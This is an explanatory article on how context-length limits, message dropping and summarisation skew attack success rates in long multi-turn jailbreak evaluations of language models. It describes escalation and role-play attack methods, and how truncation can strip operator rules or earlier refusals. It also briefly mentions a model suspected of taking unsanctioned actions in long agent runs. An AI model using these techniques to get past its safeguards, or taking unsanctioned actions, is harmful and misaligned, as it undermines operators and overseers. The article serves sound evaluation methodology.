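# How Context-Length Limits Distort Safety Evaluations Based on Long Adversarial Dialogues

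## Long adversarial dialogues and the context window

In a multi-turn safety evaluation, an adversarial user talks to a language model, often for dozens of exchanges, and tries to get it to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The result is usually a single percentage, the share of attempts that worked. Researchers use these percentages to argue that one model is more vulnerable than another, or that a new safeguard has helped.

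A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, though. When a dialogue exceeds that limit, the test software has to drop or shorten part of it, or stop. Any of these can change the percentage even if the model's safety hasn't changed.

### Tokens, the window and the resent history

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are chunks of characters. A common English word is usually one token, and a rarer word is usually several. A thousand tokens is about 750 English words, according to a rule of thumb in the introductory guide *Tokens and context*. Each model splits text differently, so the same conversation can take more tokens in one model than in another.

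The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process in one call, input and output together. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists what counts toward it: the system prompt (the operator's instructions, which normally come before the first user message), every message so far, documents and images, tool definitions, the reply the model is writing, and the "thinking" text that many models produce before they answer. OpenAI's developer guide counts tokens the same way. Anthropic's newer models accept 1 million tokens and its older ones 200,000, while GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that attack researchers still test, accepts 128,000. The configured limit, which is the limit in force in a given test, can be far lower than these maximums.

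A chat model keeps nothing between calls, so the software normally resends the whole conversation with each new message. This is why the model seems to remember earlier messages. In a toy example from Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the first request contains one short greeting and uses 12 input tokens. The second contains that greeting, the model's reply and a new question, and uses 30. The model's answer is 309 tokens long, and the software adds these tokens to the input of the third request.

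Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their own servers, so that a developer sends only the new message. With OpenAI, this saves no room in the context window, because the company still counts and bills the earlier messages as input on every call.

The arithmetic is simple. Write S for the length of the system prompt, u₁, u₂ and so on for the user's messages, and r₁, r₂ and so on for the model's replies. At turn t the following sum has to fit within the limit:

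S + (u₁ + r₁) + … + (uₜ₋₁ + rₜ₋₁) + uₜ + rₜ

The model's own replies count toward the context limit, so a model that writes long replies fills its window faster than one that answers the same questions briefly. Hidden thinking can widen the difference, since Anthropic's newer models keep the thinking from earlier turns in the window by default, while many of its older ones remove it. Two conversations could therefore look identical on screen while one model is much closer to its limit.

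Resending also means that the model sees only the history the software sends, which matters more for safety tests. Developers can even write the model's side of the earlier conversation by hand, as Anthropic's guide explains. If evaluation code leaves out the first ten messages, the model answers as though they never existed.

### How a multi-turn evaluation runs

The evaluation involves three parties. The target is the model under test. The attacker, a person or another language model, plays the user. The judge, also a person or a model, labels the target's replies safe or unsafe. When the attacker or judge is a model, its own context window can also fill up.

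The attacker starts with an objective, a specific harmful task that the target should refuse, such as helping to build a phishing website. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) took 159 objectives from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests.

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 multi-turn attacks in *SoK* and described the loop they share. In each turn, the attacker looks at the dialogue so far and sends a message, the target replies to that message and the history together, and a judge scores the result against the objective. The dialogue ends in success if the score reaches a threshold. Otherwise the loop repeats until the turn budget (the maximum number of exchanges) runs out, and the attack counts as a failure. The loop does not account for a dialogue that runs out of room in the context window before either of these happens.

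Evaluators use long dialogues partly because a target that refuses a blunt request may comply after a gradual approach. When Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o, asking outright worked 12% of the time, repeating the request after each refusal worked 18% of the time, and escalating from harmless related topics worked 71% of the time. Developers also have reason to think that length itself can weaken safeguards. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. It gave the example of ChatGPT correctly pointing someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, then offering an answer that goes against the safeguards many messages later.

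OpenAI has since claimed that an updated GPT-5 is over 95% reliable in longer conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further updates for risk that emerges over time. These are the company's own accounts, and a test of two or three turns could not confirm or refute them.

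### Three rates under one name

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. That sounds unambiguous and isn't. In a dialogue with thirty replies, someone has to decide which of them can make the attack a success. At least three rates are in use:

- Any-turn ASR is the share of dialogues in which the judge labels at least one reply unsafe within the turn budget. This is the success criterion in Li and colleagues' loop.
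- Final-turn ASR is the share of dialogues in which the last reply is unsafe, whatever came before it.
- The unsafe share at turn t is the fraction of replies at that turn which the judge labels unsafe, among the dialogues that got that far.

The choice between final-turn and any-turn scoring can greatly change the attack success rate (ASR). Li and colleagues tested Qwen2, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with one schedule of escalating requests and recorded unsafe response rates of 36%, 90%, 18% and 10% over four rounds. If the same dialogues ran through all four rounds, the final-turn ASR is 10% and the any-turn ASR is at least 90%.

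Final-turn ASR also depends on what ends the dialogue. In *SEMA-Auto*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that decides when to stop, ideally just after the target has complied. An attacker with a fixed-length script continues past that point and, they note, may push the target back toward refusal. They therefore report final-turn ASR alongside an any-turn rate over the first ten turns. A context limit can also end a dialogue, in which case final-turn ASR is measured on the last turn that fit.

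A different weakness of any-turn ASR is that each additional turn gives the judge another chance to mislabel a reply. Suppose a judge mislabels 2% of safe replies as unsafe, independently each time. A perfectly safe model would then show an any-turn ASR of 45% over thirty turns, since 1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45. Feng and colleagues raise a version of this concern about attacks that stop as soon as a judge inside the loop accepts a reply, because some of those acceptances are chance errors by the judge.

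The unsafe share at turn t depends on which dialogues are in the denominator. If an evaluation stops each dialogue at the first successful attack, the dialogues still running at turn 20 are those in which the target gave no unsafe response in the first nineteen turns, so they are no longer a fair sample of the dialogues that began.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat a reported attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an estimand, the exact quantity the tester wants to know. They argue that two ASRs are comparable only if their estimands are. In one published comparison they discuss, two attacks scored 89% and 31%, but the higher-scoring attack had 392 sampled replies per objective and the other had one. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try will work at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the comparison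 established very little about which attack was better.

Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. The comparison is almost literal for long dialogues. If a model's conversations all end at turn 20 because the context window is full, the tester has measured a twenty-turn survival rate, even if the planned limit was thirty turns.

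### How running out of room becomes a confound

Reply length can be a confound, meaning a factor other than the one being studied that differs between the things being compared and also affects the result.

Take two models that are equally safe, in the sense that each has a 3% chance of giving way at every turn. Test both with a turn budget of 30 and a configured limit of 32,000 tokens. The system prompt takes 500 tokens, each attacker message takes 150, and the software reserves 2,000 for the next reply. Model A always answers in 400 tokens and model B in 1,400. A's dialogues can reach turn 30 with plenty of room left. B's dialogues fit nineteen turns and overflow on the twentieth. A tester who scores every dialogue without an unsafe reply as a failed attack will expect these any-turn rates:

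| | Turns that fit | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (400-token replies) | all 30 | 1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 60% |
| Model B (1,400-token replies) | 19 | 1 − 0.97¹⁹ ≈ 44% |

B looks 16 percentage points safer only because its replies are wordier. The constant 3% is made up, and real models presumably become easier or harder to sway as a dialogue goes on. But a gap will appear as long as an attack has some chance of succeeding between turns 20 and 30.

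Models differ widely in how quickly they fill their context windows. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) covers long agent tasks rather than adversarial chats, but the mechanism is the same. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, reasoned at much greater length than the other models and hit a one-million-token limit in 153 of 200 runs, compared with 6 of 500 for its successor, Opus 5. The investigators suspect that Opus 4.8 would have taken unsanctioned actions more often if its runs had been able to continue.

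The most relevant numbers on how missing turns affect attack success come from Zhang and colleagues, who ran five published attacks under two budgets. One allowed up to 50 interactions with the target, and the other allowed at most 10, with limited retries and no restarts. Against GPT-5, the success rate of an attack called CoA fell from 81.1% to 45.9% under the smaller budget, and that of ActorBreaker fell from 35.2% to 15.1%. Crescendo, which starts with innocent questions and builds on the target's own answers, barely changed (24.1% and 24.8%). Because several restrictions changed together, these drops can't be attributed to fewer turns alone, but they show that the success rate of some attacks depends heavily on how long the attacker may keep trying. A context limit works like an additional, unannounced turn budget that differs from model to model.

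When an evaluation stops at the first success, the dialogues that grow long enough to reach the context limit are mostly those in which the target has refused so far. *PsychoPass* (2026) draws on 7,525 Crescendo attacks against four open models, with a cap of eight turns. The successful attacks ended after 3.3 turns on average, and every failed one used all eight.

The context limit can affect the reported score in two ways. One is by changing the model's input. The software removes or summarises earlier messages, and from then on the target model is answering a different conversation from the one in the tester's log. The lost text might be the attacker's gradual build-up or the operator's safety instructions, so it isn't obvious in advance whether the attack becomes harder or easier.

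The other way a context limit can distort the rate is by changing which dialogues and turns it covers, even though the target receives every message intact. The rates for Models A and B differed because the test of B had no turns after the nineteenth.

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) reports attacks on 200 objectives, with 149 confirmed successes. The other 51 runs broke down because the attacker's prompt exceeded a limit of 8,192 tokens, and the researchers did not classify them as failed attacks. But the reported attack success rate of 74.5% is 149 out of 200, which keeps the 51 runs in the denominator as if they were failures. Excluding them gives 149 out of 149, or 100%. If every run had fit within the limit, the rate for all 200 objectives could have been anywhere from 74.5% to 100%.

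## How a dialogue reaches the limit and what the software then does

### Finding the overflow turn

A dialogue overflows at the first turn where the text going to the model, plus the room the software reserves for the reply, exceeds the configured limit. Write R for that reserve and add it to the sum given earlier. If the system prompt has length S, every attacker message length u and every reply length r, the total at turn t is:

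N(t) = S + t·u + (t − 1)·r + R

The last turn that fits under a limit L is then (L − S − R + r) / (u + r), rounded down.

Model B, the wordier of the two invented models, has a 500-token system prompt, 150-token attacker messages, 1,400-token replies, a reserve of 2,000 tokens and a limit of 32,000. At turn 19 the total is 500 + 2,850 + 25,200 + 2,000 = 30,550, which fits. At turn 20 it is 500 + 3,000 + 26,600 + 2,000 = 32,100, which is 100 over the limit. Turn 20 would have fit with a reserve of 1,900, so the size of the reserve affects how long an attack can run, though hardly anyone considers it.

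Small changes to the setup move the overflow turn a long way:

| Change to model B's test | Last turn that fits | Overflow turn |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 19 | 20 |
| Replies of 2,000 tokens | 14 | 15 |
| 1,000 thinking tokens per turn, removed after each turn | 19 | 20 |
| 1,000 thinking tokens per turn, kept in the history | 12 | 13 |
| Configured limit of 8,192 | 4 | 5 |
| Configured limit of 4,096 | 1 | 2 |

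The two rows with thinking use a reserve of 3,000 because it has to cover both the thinking and the visible reply. Thinking that disappears after each turn doesn't reduce the number of turns here. If it stays in the history, as it does by default on Anthropic's newer models, the attacker gets seven fewer turns.

All thirty planned turns of a plain chat would need 47,600 tokens, less than a quarter of a 200,000-token window and less than 5% of a million-token one. With models that advertise windows this large, a dialogue overflows only if it contains a lot of retained thinking, big documents or tool results, or if the configured limit is far below the advertised one.

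### The attacker and the judge can overflow first

An attacker model reads the same dialogue as the target, plus its own instructions and often its private notes on what to try next. Suppose the attacker also has a limit of 32,000 tokens, with 3,000 tokens of instructions, 300 tokens of notes per turn and a reserve of 1,000. It overflows at turn 17, three turns before model B. The 51 broken runs in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* failed in much the same way.

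A judge that reads only the latest reply will rarely exceed its context limit, but one that reads the whole dialogue has to fit its scoring instructions and every message, including the reply it is scoring. With 1,500 tokens of instructions, a reserve of 500 and a limit of 8,192, it would overflow by 8 tokens on model B's fourth turn. If the serving software then cuts text from the start of the prompt, it may cut the scoring instructions first. The tester would still get a label for every turn and would see nothing wrong in the dialogue itself.

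An overflow record should name the model that overflowed. Because token counts differ between models, the tester has to count a dialogue's tokens separately for the target, the attacker and the judge.

### Advertised and configured limits

A model's context limit can depend on where it runs. In June 2026, Anthropic listed a window of 1 million tokens for Claude Opus 4.8 on its own API and on the Amazon and Google clouds, but 200,000 on Microsoft Foundry. Two teams could test the same model and report the same advertised window but still have limits that differ by a factor of five.

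The gap can be much wider for models that testers run themselves. Ollama is a popular program for running open models on one's own computer, and accounts of its default limit differ. Ollama's *Context length* ties the default to the memory on the graphics card: 4,000 tokens below 24 GiB, 32,000 between 24 and 48 GiB, and 256,000 from 48 GiB up. Ollama's *FAQ*, in a copy from the same day in May 2026, gives 4,096 for everyone. Older accounts give 2,048, which was correct until version 0.6.7 raised the default to 4,096, according to tidely in *ollama*. The FAQ's figure looks like a leftover from before the memory-based rule, although a machine with a small graphics card would still get about that many tokens.

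An evaluation script that doesn't change this setting could therefore run with a limit of 4,000 tokens on a laptop and 256,000 on a server. The command `ollama ps` shows the actual limit for each loaded model, which is more reliable than the documentation.

Setting a limit in the client doesn't guarantee that the server uses it. In *Ollama truncating input prompt context size*, a user of the document-search program RagFlow set the maximum to 8,192 tokens in two places, but Ollama kept running at 4,096.

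Defaults also change between versions. In December 2025, Debian's manual for the server in llama.cpp, an open-source engine for running models locally, listed a default context size of 4,096 tokens. By August 2026, Debian's *llama-server* manual listed the default as the size specified in the model file. But another option, on by default, adjusts settings the user has left unset so that everything fits in memory, and it can reduce the context size to 4,096 tokens. A tester who doesn't set the context size might therefore get the full window or a small fraction of it.

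### Rejecting the request

The simplest thing the software can do at overflow is refuse the call. OpenAI's Responses API, which developers use to send requests to its models, disables truncation by default and returns a 400 (bad request) error. Anthropic does the same on every model when the input alone is larger than the window, with the message "prompt is too long".

llama.cpp has had its own error type for this since September 2025, when ngxson (2025), in *server*, added it. A sample from Docker shows how informative the error can be, since it gives both the size of the request, 8,860 tokens, and the space available, 8,192.

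When the software rejects a request for exceeding the limit, the model never processes it, so the system prompt and all other messages stay unchanged and the rejection can't alter the target's behaviour. The dialogue ends unless something shortens it. Rejection also leaves a clearer record than the other ways of handling the limit.

The evaluation code can still mishandle the error. If it catches the error and retries with the same history, it will get the same error. If it records an empty reply and moves on, the judge will probably label that reply safe. A tester who reads only the final table would then mistake the missing reply for a refusal.

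### Stopping partway through a reply

Anthropic's models from the Claude 4.5 generation onward accept a request whose input fits in the context window, even if the input and the maximum reply length together exceed it. If the reply reaches the end of the window, it stops there. Older Claude models reject such a request with an error unless the developer opts in to the newer behaviour.

Suppose Model B followed the newer rule with its limit of 32,000 tokens. At turn 20 the input is 30,100 tokens, so the full reply of 1,400 fits. At turn 21 the input is 31,650 tokens, and the reply breaks off after 350. At turn 22 the input is 32,150 tokens, and the server rejects it. Under the older rule, with the maximum reply length set to 2,000, the dialogue would have ended before the reply at turn 20. The newer rule therefore gives the attacker one more complete reply and a quarter of another.

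Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists separate stop reasons for a reply that ran out of room in the context window (`model_context_window_exceeded`), one that reached its own length cap (`max_tokens`), and one that a safety classifier blocked (`refusal`). A safety evaluation should record these separately, because a reply that ran out of room after 350 tokens might have gone on to refuse or to comply.

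The stop reason arrives inside a successful response, so code that only checks for errors will miss it. The end of the reply is missing, but the system prompt and the rest of the input are intact.

Local engines give weaker signs that a dialogue has reached the limit. In llama.cpp, code from *server : add --no-context-shift option* stops the reply at the limit and sets a `truncated` flag. Since May 2025, the server no longer returns an error when this happens, following *server : do not return error when running out of context* (ngxson, 2025).

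vLLM, another engine for serving open models, apparently gives less to go on. An answer on its forum, *Output truncated without reason*, describes a reply that runs out of context as ending with the reason `length`. That is the same label as for a reply that reaches its length cap. This is a forum answer and not official documentation, but a tester who sees `length` can settle the matter by adding up the tokens. If input and output together equal the configured limit, the window was full.

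### Dropping whole messages

Software can also make room by deleting earlier messages. The dialogue then continues, usually with no error, and the tester's log still contains every message.

OpenAI's Responses API drops items from a conversation that exceeds the context limit if the developer sets truncation to "auto". The documentation has differed on which items the API drops. *Response.Truncation*, from OpenAI's Java library in October 2025, describes dropping items "in the middle of the conversation". The Ruby library's documentation from March 2026 describes dropping them from the beginning, as does a passage from the API reference that a developer quotes in *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. It isn't clear whether OpenAI changed the behaviour or corrected the description.

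In a multi-turn attack, it matters a lot whether the software drops text from the beginning or the middle. Dropping from the beginning removes the attacker's opening messages, while dropping from the middle can keep them and remove what came next. Neither description mentions the system prompt, so a tester who uses "auto" shouldn't assume that the prompt is kept. The only routine sign of truncation is an input token count lower than the number of tokens sent.

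Ollama's code is more explicit. In version 0.5.13, Ollama built the prompt as follows:

1. It started with the latest message, which it always kept.
2. It worked backwards through the history, adding one earlier message at a time.
3. At each step it put any still earlier system messages in front and counted the tokens.
4. When the count exceeded the limit, it stopped and dropped everything older, apart from those system messages.

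The system prompt therefore survives this step. The count doesn't include space for the reply, so the full prompt can take up nearly the whole window and leave the model almost no room to answer. If model B ran under this rule and always produced its full reply, the software would drop the first exchange at turn 22 and one more old exchange for each new one after that. The model would always have the recent part of the conversation, but it would permanently lose the attacker's opening.

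Ollama recorded the deletion only at the "debug" level of its log, which is meant for developers. Later versions may behave differently. Ollama's interface now has one setting that controls this deletion and another that controls whether the history shifts when a reply reaches the limit.

Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* describes an automatic setting that splits attached documents into pieces, ranks them by relevance and drops the lowest-ranked. The setting never drops the last few messages, and it returns an error if those don't fit along with a single document.

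A chat application can behave differently from the API behind it. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces such as claude.ai can run on a "first in, first out" basis, dropping the oldest text as new text arrives. Some products tell the user when they remove text. In the thread *The server cleared a prefix of the conversation*, people on Google's developer forum report a notice that the server had cleared the start of their conversation. A tester who types attacks into a chat window may be testing the model on a different history from a colleague who runs the same attack through the API.

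### Trimming before the request leaves

Sometimes the evaluation code shortens a request before sending it, so the model provider never receives an oversized one. *Build the Chat Prompt*, from the documentation of the Python chat library kani, gives a typical example. The library subtracts the desired reply length from the context size, then works backwards through the history and leaves out earlier messages that don't fit. Messages on a separate "always included" list stay in.

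Without such a list, the software may remove the system prompt. In LangChain's *trim messages*, a guide to a widely used toolkit, the developer has to turn on the `includeSystem` option to be sure of keeping the initial system message. The guide's first example trims a conversation to 45 tokens without this option, leaving only two user messages and one reply. A safety test built on that example would continue after the software had removed the operator's instructions.

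Client-side trimming leaves no trace on the server. The trimmed request fits within the context limit, the server reports the number of tokens it received, and the stop reason is normal, so only the evaluation code can record what it removed.

### Cutting or shifting tokens

Some engines ignore message boundaries and cut the prompt as a single string of tokens. A log line from Ollama 0.12.5, quoted in the RagFlow discussion, shows a prompt of 4,339 tokens, a limit of 4,096, and a setting that keeps the first 4 tokens. The user complained that the cut was removing the instruction. If the 243 missing tokens came right after those first 4, a 500-token system prompt at the start would have lost almost half its text.

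This probably doesn't contradict the message-by-message rule in Ollama's older code. That rule never drops the system messages or the latest message, so together they can still be too long, and code further down then has to cut the prompt. The cut leaves a warning in the server's log, but giocomai, a developer who reported the same problem, noted that the fault is "annoyingly invisible" to anyone who isn't watching that log. The log line in giocomai's report shows a prompt of 8,923 tokens cut to 2,048.

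llama.cpp has a related feature called context shift, which makes room while the model is still writing. *server : remove self-extend features* contains the code. It keeps a set number of tokens from the start, discards half of what comes after them, moves the rest forward and lets the model continue. The number to keep is 0 by default, apart from a possible start marker. With a full window of 8,192 tokens, a shift would therefore discard about the oldest 4,096. For model B that includes the whole system prompt and more than two full exchanges. The server writes a warning to its log, and the reply can look perfectly ordinary.

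In August 2025, llama.cpp maintainer ggerganov switched context shift off by default because it was "causing a lot of confusion" (ggerganov, 2025). He strongly advised against using it for chat, where it can destroy the formatting that separates one speaker's message from the next. A cut in the middle of a message could leave the model with half an attacker's message, or with text that doesn't show who wrote it. For a safety test, this seems worse than losing whole messages, because the target may be responding to garbled input.

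In older versions of llama.cpp, the server cut a prompt in half if it was too long before the model had started to reply, according to prfd in *server : avoid breaking KV cache when prompt >= n_ctx*. The same prompt could therefore lose half its text in one release and produce an error in a later one. Anyone trying to reproduce an old result on a local model needs the engine's version and settings as well as the model's name.

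### Compaction

The software can replace old messages with a summary instead of deleting them. Anthropic recommends this for long conversations and offers it in beta for Claude 4.6 and later models. Its server writes the summary, and the dialogue can then continue past the limit.

OpenAI's *Compact a response* describes a call that returns every user message, followed by a single compaction item. In an adversarial dialogue the user is the attacker, so all of the attacker's messages would remain, while any earlier refusals would survive only in condensed form, if at all. At turn 20 of model B's dialogue, the call would keep the 2,850 tokens of attacker messages and condense the 26,600 tokens of replies.

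OpenAI lets developers continue a conversation by sending the ID of the previous response, but the system instructions from that response don't carry over. If the evaluation code doesn't send them again, the operator's rules drop out of the context, even when the window is far from full.

OpenAI labels the result as a compaction, so the tester can see when it happens. The tester still has to save the compacted history, because the original log no longer matches what the target model received.

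### Cuts that happen below the limit

Some losses happen well below any documented limit. In the thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer using GPT-5.2 with truncation set to "auto" found that inputs of more than about 75,000 tokens shrank to around 72,000. Another participant said that GPT-5 models accept up to 272,000 input tokens, so these requests should have fitted easily.

Another user reproduced the problem by having OpenAI's server count the same text twice. With truncation disabled, the count was 136,958 tokens, and with it set to "auto", the count was 72,002. The user then split a similar text into separate messages. Two messages of about 68,000 tokens each went through whole. When one of the two was 77,951 tokens long, 5,949 tokens went missing, which leaves exactly 72,002. The cap seems to apply to each message rather than to the whole conversation.

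OpenAI didn't confirm the fault in the thread. The first developer reported trying several models, but the figures in the thread are all for GPT-5.2, and two users' tests don't show how widespread the fault was. The figures are consistent with each other, though. Ordinary attacker messages are far too short to trigger such a cap, but a judge's input is more likely to, because evaluation code often pastes a whole transcript into one message.

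A model can also get worse before the software removes anything. Anthropic says that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, an effect it calls context rot. On LongBench Pro, a benchmark of tasks on long texts, the model GLM-4.6 became unstable when inputs approached its limit. Those tasks aren't adversarial dialogues, so the finding doesn't show whether a model near its limit is easier or harder to attack. But it does suggest that testers shouldn't assume the model behaves normally in every turn before overflow.

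The software may also tell the model how much space is left in its context window. Anthropic's API tells Claude Sonnet 5 and a few older models the size of their window, then updates them on the remaining space after each tool call. These messages could therefore change what such a model reads as a long test with tools fills the window. Anthropic's latest models don't get these messages.

### A test for hidden truncation

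Before running any attacks, a tester can check for lost text by putting a harmless marker in the first message and seeing whether the model can still repeat it as the dialogue grows.

The marker should be impossible to guess and dull, such as "the green notebook is on shelf 4718", because a phrase that sounds like a password may prompt a refusal. The tester then adds enough ordinary conversation to bring the total to a chosen length and asks where the notebook is. Sensible lengths would be a quarter, a half, three quarters and nine tenths of the configured limit, then just under it and just over it. Each length needs a fresh dialogue. If the tester keeps asking in the same one, the model's earlier answers will contain the marker, and the model could repeat it from those answers long after the first message is gone.

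The test has to use the same software, settings and message format as the real evaluation. Putting different markers in the system prompt, the first message and the middle of the dialogue helps show what the software drops. If the system prompt's marker remains but the first message's marker is gone, the software is probably keeping the system prompt and dropping old messages. If only the middle marker is gone, it may be dropping messages from the middle.

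For every call, the tester records the number of tokens in the full dialogue and the number of input tokens the server reports. The tester has to count the full dialogue before any client-side trimming, or the two numbers will match even though text is missing. This count should also use the target model's own counting method. With OpenAI's API, the tester can request one count with truncation disabled and another with truncation set to "auto", as the forum user did.

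Small differences are normal because the software adds formatting around each message. Caching, which lets a server reuse text it has already processed, can produce a larger difference. With caching on, Anthropic splits the input count across three fields, which the tester has to add together.

If the reported count stops rising while the dialogue keeps growing, the software may be truncating the dialogue. *Inconsistent prompt_eval_count for Large Prompts in Ollama Python Library* (surajyadav91, 2024) describes a case in which the count Ollama returned stayed at 1,026 however long the prompt was. The count alone doesn't prove truncation, but the marker can help confirm it.

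| Marker | Token counts | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled | Match | The first message arrived, and probably everything else did |
| Recalled | Server's count is lower | Text is missing elsewhere, a summary kept the marker, or the count leaves out cached text |
| Not recalled | Match | The text arrived and the model failed to use it, or declined to answer |
| Not recalled | Server's count is lower | The software removed the first message |

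A failed recall doesn't prove truncation. The model may have received the marker but failed to find it among tens of thousands of tokens, as happens with context rot. It might also fail by chance, so each length needs several tries. It helps to ask the same question in two control dialogues, a very short one and a long one with the marker near the end. If the model fails in these as well, the problem is the question or the model refusing to answer.

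If the counts match and the model recalls the marker in short dialogues but not in long ones, the weakness is probably in the model. A safety evaluation should keep it in the score, since real users will encounter it too. If the server's count stops rising at 4,096 just as recall fails, the fault is in the test setup, and the tester should raise the limit and rerun the dialogues before scoring anything.

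## How dropping earlier messages changes an attack's outcome

A tester who finds that text is missing must still work out how its loss affected the score, which depends on what the text was. A long adversarial dialogue contains text that restrains the target, such as the operator's rules and the target's own refusals, and text that helps the attacker, such as a story the two have agreed on or an earlier reply in which the target made a concession. Software that cuts text by token count doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

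### What the target can lose

The clearest example is a dropped system prompt. If an operator has told a model to avoid a subject and the software removes that instruction, the model has only its training to go on. A well-trained model should still refuse the most dangerous requests, but it probably won't follow a rule specific to the operator, such as a bank's rule that its assistant must not recommend shares. Losing the system prompt should therefore affect tests of operator rules more than tests that use plainly harmful requests.

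Trimming methods that keep the most recent text are especially prone to losing instructions and the order of events, according to *Protocol-Preserving Context Trimming for Agentic Workflows* (2026). That paper covers agents doing long tasks, not attacks, but an instruction at the top of the history is equally at risk of being dropped in both. The agent planning system described in *ReCAP* (2025) repeats the full rules every ten calls to prevent "rule amnesia".

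A refusal in the history makes another refusal more likely, because language models tend to continue the pattern of the preceding text. When the software deletes the refusal, it usually deletes the attacker's blunt request too, so the target loses both its earlier answer and a clue to what the user wants. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (2026) suggests a defence in which the target keeps a compact record of the exchanges it refused.

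Dropping earlier messages can also weaken an attack. Many multi-turn attacks end with a message like "now write the last part", which means nothing without the messages before it. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn attacks, shows that prompts that look harmless on their own can become effective after earlier turns, and that success increases with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm where single-turn attacks did worst, the gain from extending the attack to six turns was as high as 44.8%. However, the single-turn attacks used differently written prompts, so this doesn't show how well the same final message would work without its history.

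Earlier replies in which the target made concessions have the opposite effect of refusals. They set a pattern of helping, and the attacker can refer back to them.

Dropping some messages will not change an attack's outcome. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) found that an attack's success depends on only a few turns, and that these turns vary with the stage of the conversation and the target model. Dropping the same ten messages could therefore change one model's behavior but not another's.

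### One dialogue under three truncation rules

In a hypothetical six-turn dialogue, the context limit is set to 4,000 tokens. The system prompt takes 500 tokens and contains an operator's rule against discussing one subject. Each attacker message takes 200 tokens, each reply takes 600, and the software reserves 600 for the next reply.

In turn 1 the attacker and the target agree on a story and on a nickname for the forbidden subject. In turn 2 the attacker asks too bluntly and the target refuses. In turn 3 the attacker makes a milder request and gets a partial answer. Turns 4 and 5 are harmless talk about the story. In turn 6 the attacker makes the decisive request, using the nickname and asking the target to go further than it did in turn 3.

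By then the whole dialogue, with the reserve, needs 5,300 tokens, which is 1,300 too many. The software could drop the oldest text whatever it is. It could drop the oldest exchanges but keep the system prompt. Or it could keep both the system prompt and the opening exchange, and drop messages from the middle. The target would then see the following at turn 6:

| Part of the dialogue | Drop the oldest | Drop the oldest, keep the system prompt | Drop the middle |
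|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt with the operator's rule | Gone | Seen | Seen |
| Turn 1: story and nickname | Gone | Gone | Seen |
| Turn 2: blunt request and refusal | Seen | Gone | Gone |
| Turn 3: milder request and partial answer | Seen | Seen | Gone |
| Turns 4 and 5: harmless talk | Seen | Seen | Seen |
| Turn 6: decisive request | Seen | Seen | Seen |
| Tokens, including the reserve | 4,000 | 3,700 | 3,700 |

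Dropping the oldest text removes the rule, which helps the attacker. But it also removes the nickname's definition and leaves the refusal in place. The target might ask what the user means by the nickname.

If the software keeps the system prompt, the target has the rule and its partial answer from turn 3, but not its refusal. The nickname is undefined here too, though the turn 3 exchange may make its meaning clear enough.

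Dropping the middle messages leaves the target with the operator's rule and the nickname, so it can interpret the request and recognize that the operator forbids it. The target's refusal and partial answer are gone, so "further than before" no longer refers to anything in the remaining messages.

Nobody could say which version has the highest success rate without running them. All three tests would report the same attack, model and limit.

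The same rule can also help the attacker at one turn and hurt the attacker at the next. This dialogue first overflows at turn 5, when it needs 4,500 tokens, and dropping the oldest 500 removes exactly the system prompt. If that cut has any effect, it should help the attacker. At turn 6, the rule also drops the attacker's set-up. If the dialogue continued with messages of the same length, the rule would drop the refusal at turn 7 and the partial answer at turn 8.

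Published systems use rules close to all three, though for agents and reasoning tests and not for attacks:

- *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that deletes its oldest messages until the history is below 60% of the budget, so a single overflow can remove many messages at once. It keeps a separate note of the essential facts of its task.
- *XDomainBench* (2026), a test of scientific reasoning, always keeps the system message, the current instruction and the most recent history, and drops the oldest history first.
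- *ReCAP* keeps its first prompt, which contains the rules and some examples. If the model's server still reports an overflow, it deletes the next 32 messages and tries again. In an ordinary chat that would be sixteen exchanges.

### Cutting the history on purpose

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind *SoK*, came closest to directly testing the effect of dropping earlier messages in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*. They built a role-play attack called STAR, whose dialogues are a series of scenes. They then edited the earlier scenes and left the final request unchanged, so any change in the target's compliance had to come from the history.

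| Edit to the history | Compliance with the same final request |
|---|---|
| Keep only the first 30% or 50% of each scene | Lower |
| Keep only the last scene, or only the last two | Lower with two scenes than with one |
| Shuffle the scenes (average of three random orders) | Substantially lower |
| Insert a refusal at the start, middle or end | Lower in every position, with a stronger effect later on |
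| Replace the first scene with a firm refusal | Lower, and one of the strongest effects |

In a separate test, Li and colleagues removed the history, so the target received each message as a new conversation. The target was Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and the harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, a public set of 100. The attack's success rate fell by 25.5%, the largest drop from removing any single component. Removing the retry step, which lets the attacker try other wordings when a reply is less compliant than the one before, lowered the rate by 19.7%.

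The complete attack works about nine times in ten, so after a 25.5% drop, roughly two-thirds of attacks would still succeed with no history, whether the figure means percentage points or a relative fall. One reason may be that STAR puts its role-play framing into every message, so removing earlier messages has less effect.

These edits to the history were deliberate and not caused by a context limit. Shortening every scene to its first half also cuts recent scenes, which dropping the oldest messages would leave intact. Keeping only the last one or two scenes imitates overflow better. Even then, the final request was fixed, whereas in a live test the attacker would read the target's altered replies and adapt.

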